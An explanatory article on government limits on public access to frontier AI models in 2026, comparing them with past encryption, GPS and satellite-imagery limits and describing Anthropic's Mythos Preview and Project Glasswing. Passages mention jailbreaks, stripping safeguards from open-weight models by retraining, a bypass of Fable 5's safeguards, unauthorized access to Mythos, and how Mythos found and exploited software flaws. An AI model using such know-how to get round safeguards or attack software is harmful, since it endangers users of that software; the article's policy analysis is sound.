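# Government limits on public access to advanced AI models: whether national security could set a ceiling on what ordinary people may use

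## What a ceiling on public AI use would mean

A ceiling on public AI use is a limit that a government sets, by decision or by pressure, on the AI capability available to people who have no vetted employer, security clearance or place on a list of approved customers. The limit applies to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

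Until 2026, the companies that built advanced AI models decided when the public got them. That June, the United States government intervened three times. On June 2, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI opened its new GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. The Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) called this kind of government vetting unprecedented.

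Even without a ceiling, the public never has the best model, because companies test each new model and let their own staff use it before selling it. In early 2026, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, estimated that unreleased models were about two months ahead of public ones. Only what a government adds to that gap counts as a ceiling. If officials hold back a finished model for three weeks, the gap grows from about two months to nearly three.

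### Hosted and downloadable models

Most people use a model through an app or a website. Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Both routes lead to a hosted model, which runs on machines the company controls, so the user never holds a copy. The third route is to download the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that turn a question into an answer. A model whose weights anyone can download and run is called an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, sorts the options into seven steps from fully closed to fully open. The step that matters for a government is the one where the company releases the weights.

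Whoever hosts a model can withdraw it within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company moved at once to disable both models for all customers when it received the Commerce Department's letter. A host can also take smaller steps, such as monitoring users' requests, closing an account, or repairing its safeguards (the filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests or pass them to a weaker model) for every user at once. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes grading access by risk. For the strongest models, it relies on the host's ability to check users' identities, keep logs and revoke access.

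Nobody has those powers over a downloaded model. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the copies they store, which deters many casual misusers, but anyone who saved the files can keep running and sharing them. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A user with some skill can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates that method as ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defenses added afterwards, though it may weaken the model's useful abilities. Nobody can recall the files once they are released, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, describes as having "no undo button". Because the files also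 cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

A government can tighten limits on a hosted model at any time, but it can restrict an open-weight model only before release, and it has little power to do that if the developer is in another country. A ceiling on hosted models also has little effect below the level of the best open-weight model, because people can use that model instead. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If a government held hosted models back for longer than that, it would mostly push people to open-weight models, or at least those people who have the hardware or can pay a hosting firm to run the model for them.

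### Four forms of ceiling

The bluntest ceiling withholds the whole model from the public. A student could read about a new model, open the app and find only the old one, with no release date for the new one.

A government can instead leave the model on sale but block certain subjects, most often hacking and biology. The owner of a small online shop could still get a good product page from the model, but if she asked whether a stranger could break into her checkout page, the model would refuse or a weaker model would answer.

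A delay is the mildest form of ceiling, at least on paper. For example, a two-person accounting firm might get a model in August that the bank across the street has used since July. Companies call it staged release when they give a model to a small group first and to everyone later, and a government-imposed delay usually looks the same to the accountants.

Access can also depend on who the user is. For example, an American and a Canadian engineer might work on the same project in the same Chicago office, but only the American could log in.

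In practice, one form of limit can turn into another. The June 12 order restricted access by nationality, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A limit on foreigners therefore became a shutdown for Americans as well. The alternative would have been to verify every user's nationality, and a nationality rule for a mass-market product leaves few other options. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in the meantime to allow the collection of citizenship data, and Gizmodo reported that users were uneasy about the prospect of proving who they are before they can open a tool they depend on.

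### The argument for limits and the argument for openness

Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the goal is to repair it or to break in through it, so a model that is good at finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers. If everyone gets the model at the same time, attackers may well come out ahead, because defenders have to write a repair and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that lacks it. Giving defenders the model first gives them time to make the repairs. Anthropic followed this reasoning in April 2026 when it limited Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws, to a group of selected organizations.

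The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens the treatment of AI in Executive Order 14409 to existing controls on sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The comparison is limited because a laser's destination can help show its purpose, while two people can send a hosted model the same words for opposite reasons. By Anthropic's account, the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that alarmed the government consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. A filter that blocks such requests also blocks people trying to repair software. This is one reason officials who begin by restricting subjects tend to end up restricting access by identity, since a user's name and employer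 might reveal a threat that the request does not.

What a ceiling would achieve depends on whether the restricted model can do something that attackers cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic said that models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the bypass had shown. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. After the earlier attempt to restrict Mythos, experts soon saw similar abilities, present or imminent, at other companies, including some in China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Specialists use the term "marginal risk" for the danger that a release adds to what existing models already pose. Judging models by marginal risk favors release, perhaps too much. Each new model may add only a little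 risk to the one before, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these small additions can compound into a large one.

The case for openness also starts with cyber defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that many companies with early access to Mythos were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses, and that the halt would cut this work short. Smaller defenders may not get early access at all. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the early partners of Anthropic and OpenAI have often included major corporate customers. A small firm that looks after the computers of a dozen dental practices is unlikely to be among them. Executive Order 14409 seems to respond to this problem,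 since it tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to the strongest models where appropriate.

Outside researchers would also lose, because they cannot check a model they cannot use. A startup that waits a month for a tool its larger rival already has may lose customers in the meantime. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* observes that American developers as a group could be slowed by limits that Chinese developers do not face.

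A ceiling would also give whoever grants access the power to reward friendly firms and shut out hostile ones. Outsiders would have trouble telling favoritism from caution if the reasons stayed secret. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, complained in The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) that nobody outside knows which factors officials weigh when deciding who may use a model. Even someone who fully accepts the security argument can want to know who has access and why.

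### Companies, requests and orders

Companies held models back long before any government asked them to. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay by Louise Marie Hurel published by the British defense think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages, citing the risk of disinformation. Customers who dislike one company's limit can go to a competitor, which has a strong incentive to serve them. A government can remove that option by applying the same limit to every company, so it makes sense to reserve the word "ceiling" for government limits.

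Three American bodies do most of the work in this field:

- The Commerce Department administers export controls, legal requirements to obtain a license before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign persons, through its Bureau of Industry and Security.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's secret networks; under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning that their hacking ability passes a classified threshold.
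- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the Commerce Department, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers.

CAISI now appears on its website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the Hindustan Times printed the order in full. CAISI is the body that companies know best. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But its tests are unclassified and its agreements are voluntary, while the NSA sets the threshold and the Bureau of Industry and Security holds the legal authority.

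The review under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is formally voluntary, and the order rules out reading the review as authority for mandatory licensing. But as Hurel writes, "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". The Bureau of Industry and Security can send an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it now needs an export license for a named item. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Developers asked to take part in the review now have that example in mind, and HSF Kramer concluded that the threat makes it risky to stay out.

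The GPT-5.6 release shows how hard it can be to tell who decided to limit access. OpenAI announced that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. O'Brien reported that customers needed the administration's approval. Morales, in Tom's Hardware, relayed a source's account that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against a release without approval. Three weeks later a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, but two unnamed people in the same article described it as dictating who gets access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

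A workable test for a ceiling is whether the company would have limited access even if the government had not spoken to it. OpenAI said that it wanted broad access and that this kind of process should not become the default, so the limit on GPT-5.6 counts as a ceiling even though no published order required it. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos from the public was its own, so it does not count. The test is less clear when a company welcomes the request. Hurel notes that closeness to the security establishment can bring contracts and an advantage over rivals, and a developer that wants these may need little persuasion.

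### Six questions for every case

The cases differ so much in form that a common set of questions helps in comparing them.

1. What did the government withhold? The answer may be a model, a subject or a few weeks of use. It also matters what stayed available: on June 12 Anthropic's older models kept running.
2. From whom? The people an order names and the people who lose access can be quite different groups, as American users of Fable 5 discovered.
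3. On what evidence? Anthropic said that the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern. Good evidence would show what the model can do and also that attackers could not do the same with something else.
4. By whose decision? This covers the official who signs, the law that gives the power, and what Hurel calls recourse, the means by which somebody on the wrong side of the line can challenge it.
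5. For how long? Some limits carry an end date, others end when a company meets a condition, and others simply run. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners (organizations that may use it ahead of the public) receive it, and Hurel asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was merely the number both sides could accept.
6. At what cost? Lost work, lost customers and lost trust abroad leave traces that people can count. The benefit is harder to see, because an attack that never happened leaves no record, and a ceiling that prevented a disaster can look from outside exactly like one that prevented nothing.

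## Earlier ceilings: encryption, satellite navigation and satellite images

Long before it did the same with AI, the US government kept the civilian versions of several technologies less capable than the best that existed. In the 1990s, its export rules limited most encryption sold abroad to keys weak enough for a graduate student to break in an afternoon. Until 2000, the military added an error of about 100 meters to the civilian GPS signal. American satellite companies had to blur their sharpest photographs before selling them, though regulators loosened that limit in 2014 and mostly abandoned it in 2020. Enough time has passed to see what ordinary users lost and why officials gave up these limits.

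### Encryption: 40-bit keys for export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and an attacker with no cleverer method can try every possible key until one unscrambles the message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, 65,536 times as many. A 128-bit key has a 39-digit number of possible values.

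American law classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a license from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the police wanted to keep their wiretaps working. In 1992 the NSA and a software trade association agreed on a quick review, of a week or two, for mass-market products with 40-bit keys. Anything stronger needed an individual license, so 40 bits became the effective ceiling for ordinary software sold abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the Clinton administration made exceptions in 1996, easing the rules for banks and for products with "key recovery", a feature that lets a third party hand a user's keys to the authorities.

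Software companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape, the leading browser maker of the mid-1990s, offered a US edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. Early international editions still generated a 128-bit key but sent 88 of its bits unencrypted, leaving 40 for an attacker to guess. The US edition was so inconvenient to get that most Americans ended up with the international one too. As late as Windows 2000, Microsoft's *Cryptography Export Restrictions* warned administrators with offices abroad that exportable products generally "provide much less security" than nonexportable ones.

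The weakness of 40-bit encryption became clear in January 1997, when the encryption company RSA Data Security offered prizes to anyone who could break sample messages. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 idle university computers to find the 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours. The decoded message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg (1997) reported in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he tested 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, testing all 1.1 trillion possible keys would take 11 hours, so he found the right one about a third of the way through.

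The 56-bit keys took longer. They belonged to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified messages. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, collected the results of the public contests:

| Contest | Key length | Who found the key | Time | Average speed, keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Goldberg, about 250 machines | 3.5 hours | 28 million |
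| January 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers, up to 14,000 machines in a day | about 90 days | 4.8 billion |
| January 1998 | 56 bits | Volunteers of the distributed.net project | 39 days | 19 billion |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 89 billion |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | That machine together with distributed.net | 22 hours | 199 billion |

The times depend partly on luck, so the speeds are a better guide. The July 1998 winner had tried only a quarter of the keys when it found the right one, and a complete search would have taken more than nine days. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

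The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built that machine for less than $250,000 to rebut official claims that 56-bit encryption was hard to break. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998) quotes a government witness who had told a Senate subcommittee earlier that year that breaking one 56-bit message took 14,000 computers more than four months, and that the FBI obviously had no such resources. Officials were in effect telling the public that 56 bits were enough to protect its privacy, while telling Congress that 56 bits were too many for the police. The second claim had some logic, because an agency that wants to sift foreign traffic in bulk cannot spend 56 hours on each message, though a thief after one large bank transfer can. A 40-bit limit suited such an agency well but gave the bank's customers very little protection.

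### Source code as speech

The export rules also covered the text of encryption programs, which brought them into conflict with the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the human-readable form, along with a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a license. The department answered that he did, because the program was a munition. He sued in 1995 with EFF's backing.

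In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. Later that year she held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The government then moved civilian encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and in 1997 Patel ruled against the new version too. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one. The panel objected largely to the procedure, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided for no court review.

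That victory never became binding law. The government asked for a rehearing, and the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people post source code publicly if they notified the government, and the judges sent the case back to the lower court. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, did hold in April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. These rulings relied on the fact that programmers write source code and read each other's. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or reads them for their ideas, so it is uncertain how far the reasoning would apply to AI.

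While the case was running, EFF published the full design of its code-breaking machine in a book and sold it worldwide. It released the design only on paper, because putting the same pages on the internet might have been a crime if it counted as export rather than speech.

### Why the rules gave way, and what they left behind

The government relaxed its export limits on encryption in steps. In 1998 it freed most 56-bit products from the limits, along with stronger ones for insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In September 1999 it announced that products with keys of any length could be exported to most customers after a technical review, except in countries that it listed as supporting terrorism. It published the new rules on January 14, 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes them as the outcome of a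 long struggle between the government and the computer industry, which saw them as a victory.

The lawsuits and public contests embarrassed officials, but the market had already made the government's position difficult. By the end of 1997, one security company had counted DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones. *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, a note from the time by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that foreign producers readily offered comparable encryption under the looser rules of most other industrialized countries. An Iranian or Russian official who wanted strong encryption could buy it from a company outside the United States. Weak encryption was mostly left to people who had never thought about encryption and used whatever came with their browser.

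Websites and browsers still supported the weak ciphers 15 years after the rules ended, so that they could connect to old software. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, in which someone sitting between a visitor and a website tricked the site into using an old export key. The export rules had also capped public keys, which two computers use to agree on a secret, at 512 bits. An attacker could break such a key by factoring a large number, which by 2015 cost about $100 in rented computing time. Bugs in several browsers, including Apple's Safari, made them accept the weak key. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

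Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys, followed two months later. David Adrian and colleagues described it in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). After a week of preparatory computing, they could break each connection in about a minute. They could have read traffic to 7 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. Many of the people exposed were Americans, whom the export limit had never covered.

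### GPS: a deliberate error

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. Light travels 30 meters in a tenth of a microsecond, so a tiny error in a satellite's clock makes the calculated position wrong. The Defense Department, which runs GPS, used this fact to build in a feature called Selective Availability, which made the satellites' clocks vary in a coded pattern. Military receivers held the code and could subtract the variation, but civilian receivers could not. The pattern also drifted in a way that kept people from quickly averaging out the error. According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a government briefing paper, the resulting horizontal error was on the order of 100 meters 95 percent of the time.

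Selective Availability was meant to deny enemies a precise positioning system that American taxpayers had paid for. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) notes that the feature was originally called "accuracy denial". It set a ceiling that depended on who the user was, since everyone received the same signal but only those with the code got its full accuracy.

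The military began adding deliberate error to civilian GPS signals in March 1990. It stopped that September, as American forces gathered for the Gulf War, because the army had too few military receivers and the error hindered the many soldiers carrying civilian ones. The military restored the error on July 1, 1991.

Civilians meanwhile found a way around the deliberate error in GPS. Someone with a receiver at a precisely surveyed spot can compare its true position with the one GPS gives. The difference is the error at that moment, and a radio can broadcast it so that nearby receivers can correct for it. This technique, differential GPS, removed most of the deliberate error. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was among those broadcasting corrections, so one part of the government was correcting an error that another part had introduced. A capable enemy could have set up correction stations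 too.

In 1996 President Bill Clinton promised to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within ten years, and on May 1, 2000 he announced that the degradation would end at midnight. The White House's *Statement by the President Regarding the United States' Decision to Stop Degrading* (2000) says he did this because the secretary of defense had recommended it, because it would have "minimal impact on national security" according to threat assessments, and because the military had shown it could deny GPS signals region by region when it needed to. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) reported that the civilian error would fall from 100 meters to 12. As an example of the benefit, Clinton said an ambulance crew could now tell which side of a highway to go to.

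Aviation Today collected theories that challenged the official account, including one that the timing was meant to help Vice President Al Gore's run for president. That may explain the month, but not why the Defense Department went along. Regional denial is the likelier reason, because it let the military deny GPS to enemies in a particular area without degrading the signal for everyone else. In 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without Selective Availability. According to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, this removed an uncertainty that had worried civilian users, who until then had only a president's promise that the error would not return.

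### Satellite images: half a meter per pixel

Under a 1992 law, a private American company needs a Commerce Department license to photograph the Earth from orbit. The department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues the licenses, and for years it used them to limit image resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. By early 2014 the limit was 0.5 meters, so a family car appeared as roughly nine pixels by four. DigitalGlobe, the leading American company, had two satellites that could take images at 0.41 and 0.46 meters, but according to *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*, it had to degrade those images before selling them.

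DigitalGlobe asked for a change in May 2013, arguing that foreign governments planned to launch sharper satellites than its own. Spaceflight Now reported that the decision took longer than the usual 120 days because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies weighed in before the White House approved the change. The new limit, announced in June 2014, was 0.25 meters. The company still had to wait until its next satellite, which had a resolution of 0.31 meters, had been operating for six months before it could sell that satellite's images.

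A separate 1996 law forbids American companies to sell images of Israel sharper than those commercially available elsewhere. For two decades the U.S. Department of Commerce set that limit at a resolution of 2 meters. In its *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020), the department found that foreign companies "readily and consistently" sold images of Israel at 0.4 meters, and it changed the limit to match.

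That same year NOAA applied the idea to every license. Its first draft had sorted satellites into low and high risk, and companies complained that nearly all of them would land in the high-risk group. The final version, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), ignores the risk at first and looks at what is already for sale:

- Tier 1 is for satellites whose data is substantially the same as data from sources outside American control, such as foreign companies. They get the bare minimum of conditions.
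- Tier 2 is for satellites that only other American companies can match. They must obey "shutter control", a government order to stop collecting or selling images of some area for a time.
- Tier 3 is for satellites that nobody can match. The Defense or State Department can ask for extra conditions on these, which last one year and can run to three. Anything longer takes a request from the secretary of the department concerned.

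The Defense and State Departments can argue for a different tier in a particular case. Still, the result can look perverse, because a very dangerous kind of image goes almost unregulated once a foreign company sells it. NOAA answered that it could not prevent the harm anyway. It also suspected that the old limits had made matters worse, since some companies had set up abroad to escape them. It gave the example of radar satellites, where American companies could not sell images finer than 0.5 meters while foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 meters. NOAA argued that if it only matched each foreign advance, American industry would be "no better than tied for first place".

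### The images withheld in 2026

The war with Iran, which began when the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, soon tested that reasoning. In March Planet Labs, a California company with more than 200 satellites, delayed its new pictures of the region, first by four days and then by two weeks. The company insisted in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* that this was its own decision, made after consulting experts inside and outside government. In April it told customers that the government had asked all imagery companies to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely, and it held back everything it had taken there since March 9, except pictures it approved for release case by case. Vantor, the successor to DigitalGlobe, said in the same newspaper's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold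 Iran war images* that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own policy.

Planet Labs' two-week delay was therefore its own choice, but the April blackout was a ceiling because the government had asked for it. The government did not need a shutter-control order, since companies find it hard to refuse a request from their largest customer. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), summarizing an opinion article by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, notes that the government is the largest customer of these companies.

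The security concern was real. FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations* found that MizarVision, a Chinese company, had posted satellite photos of American aircraft and ships around the start of the war, and that Iran later struck several of the sites. But American officials could not expect a Chinese company to withhold images at their request. Hindustan Times' *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort*, an article from The Economist, describes one Chinese satellite's pictures as "every bit as sharp" as Vantor's. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the Commerce Department's space office, said that Chinese and other suppliers quickly offered images of the same locations once the American companies stopped.

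The substitutes helped some people more than others. Western researchers told The Economist they were wary of paying companies with possible ties to the Chinese military, and some said Chinese companies ignored their requests. Early in the war, journalists had used American images to establish the damage to a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and that kind of work became harder. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the blackout seemed to affect the American public's understanding more than events on the battlefield.

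A defender of the request could answer that hours matter in war, and that an enemy with fewer suppliers waits longer for each picture. That may be true, but outsiders can't check because the Defense Department has declined to discuss the requests. In July Planet Labs restored about 250,000 images, which showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying the BBC, reported that the limits on images of Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza remained. Access was still only partial in late November.

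### Foreign availability

A limit loses its purpose when others supply the same thing. Export control specialists call this foreign availability, and it is the mechanism behind most of this history. Under the Commerce Department's export regulations, foreign availability exists when a foreign product is comparable in quality, the country in question can get it, and there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

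Encryption met all three conditions well before 1999, but the government took years to admit it. With satellite images, mere plans by foreign competitors helped move the limit in 2014, and by 2020 the licensing rules themselves included the principle. GPS fits the pattern less well. Russia had a rival system, GLONASS, but it was short of working satellites in 2000, and Europe's Galileo was still a plan. Differential GPS, a workaround, and a better tool for the military's purpose weakened Selective Availability, which shows that a limit can become pointless without a foreign competitor.

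During the 2026 blackout, Iran's military could get the same Chinese images that were largely unavailable to a reporter in London. Foreign availability, as the regulations define it, concerns what the adversary can get. It can therefore show that a limit is useless without measuring how much everyone else loses because of it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Each of the older limits was set as one number, in bits or meters, that engineers could measure and companies could design to, but no single number describes what an AI model can do. A model may be excellent at finding flaws in web software and poor at exploiting them, and it may find many more when given better tools or more computing time. In June 2026 the government had no public limit for AI models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, a defense analyst's essay on the order against Claude Fable 5,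 notes that the order was not based on a formal testing process or agreed threshold, and that the classified benchmarks promised ten days earlier were almost certainly unfinished.

Safeguards make measurement harder still. A model that refuses to help with hacking still has the ability, and a jailbreak may bring it out, whereas a blurred photograph stays blurred. The dispute over Fable 5 was about how well its refusals held up, and that assessment can change whenever someone finds a new way to phrase a request.

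Foreign availability is therefore also harder to establish for AI models. The Commerce Department could look at the market to see whether a foreign company sold images at 0.4 meters. But to learn whether a Chinese model matches an American one at hacking, officials have to test both, with enough effort on each for a fair comparison. Even then, the Chinese company may have a better model that it has not released. Anyone can at least test freely downloadable models such as Kimi K3.

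Officials have a better reason to limit AI than they had to limit exported encryption to 40-bit keys. Strong encryption threatened the government's ability to intercept communications, whereas an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws could quickly and directly harm people who have never used it. Even if the older limits were mistakes, a limit on AI would not necessarily be one. It could still leave defenders exposed, though, as export-grade ciphers did.

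The closest parallel is Tier 3 of the satellite rules, where the government restricts something new for a limited time while it adapts. Giving defenders early access to a powerful model has the same purpose. But a Tier 3 condition lasts at least a year, which is longer than the lead closed AI models had over downloadable ones in early 2026.

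## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: a company withholds its own model

Anthropic gave software defenders a temporary lead of this kind on its own initiative. On April 7, 2026, it announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, about 50 organizations would use it to find and repair flaws in important software, under a program called Project Glasswing.

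In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and held back the full model for nine months. By today's standards, though, GPT-2 could do little more than complete rudimentary sentences, according to Nature's *Too dangerous to release*.

### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could abuse, and an exploit is a program that abuses it. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to write exploits. Mythos Preview could do both. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this worried Anthropic's testers most. The model turned separate flaws into building blocks and joined them into a complete attack.

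*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested the model. Researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined one file each, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and reported anything it found with a demonstration. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

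One flaw the model found had been in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, for 16 years. FFmpeg splits each frame of video into slices and keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them, so that one slice has that number. The software then treats an empty spot as part of the picture and writes data where it shouldn't. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was more dangerous because it let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The search that found it cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

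Mythos Preview far outperformed the earlier Opus 4.6 at exploiting software flaws in two tests. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and it turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The team also ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, where the fifth step meant complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs that had the latest fixes installed.

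Claude Mythos gained its ability to hack through general improvements in coding and reasoning, not through training specifically for hacking, so other developers could expect the same ability to appear in their models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found that the model improved on earlier ones, with the largest gains in simulations of multi-step attacks. But it finished one of these simulations in only three of ten tries (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished it in two), and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that it could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

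### Who received the model

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and pledged $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

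Anthropic chose partners whose software many other people rely on. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a school with one part-time technician gets the repair too, although the school never uses Mythos. When Anthropic added about 150 organizations on June 2, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, health care, communications and hardware among the industries the company wanted to cover better. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements before they got access.

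Glasswing now had about 200 members, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new ones. The members' countries included Canada, Germany, India, Japan and others friendly to the United States, according to a Financial Times source cited in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this strong. In October it replaced Glasswing with a program that security professionals can apply to join.

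Although access to Mythos was limited to a short list, a handful of people in a private online forum got into it on the day Anthropic announced it. They were using it regularly when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that a model can leak to adversaries, or insiders can misuse it, without any public release.

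### Defenders first, and the repairs that lagged behind

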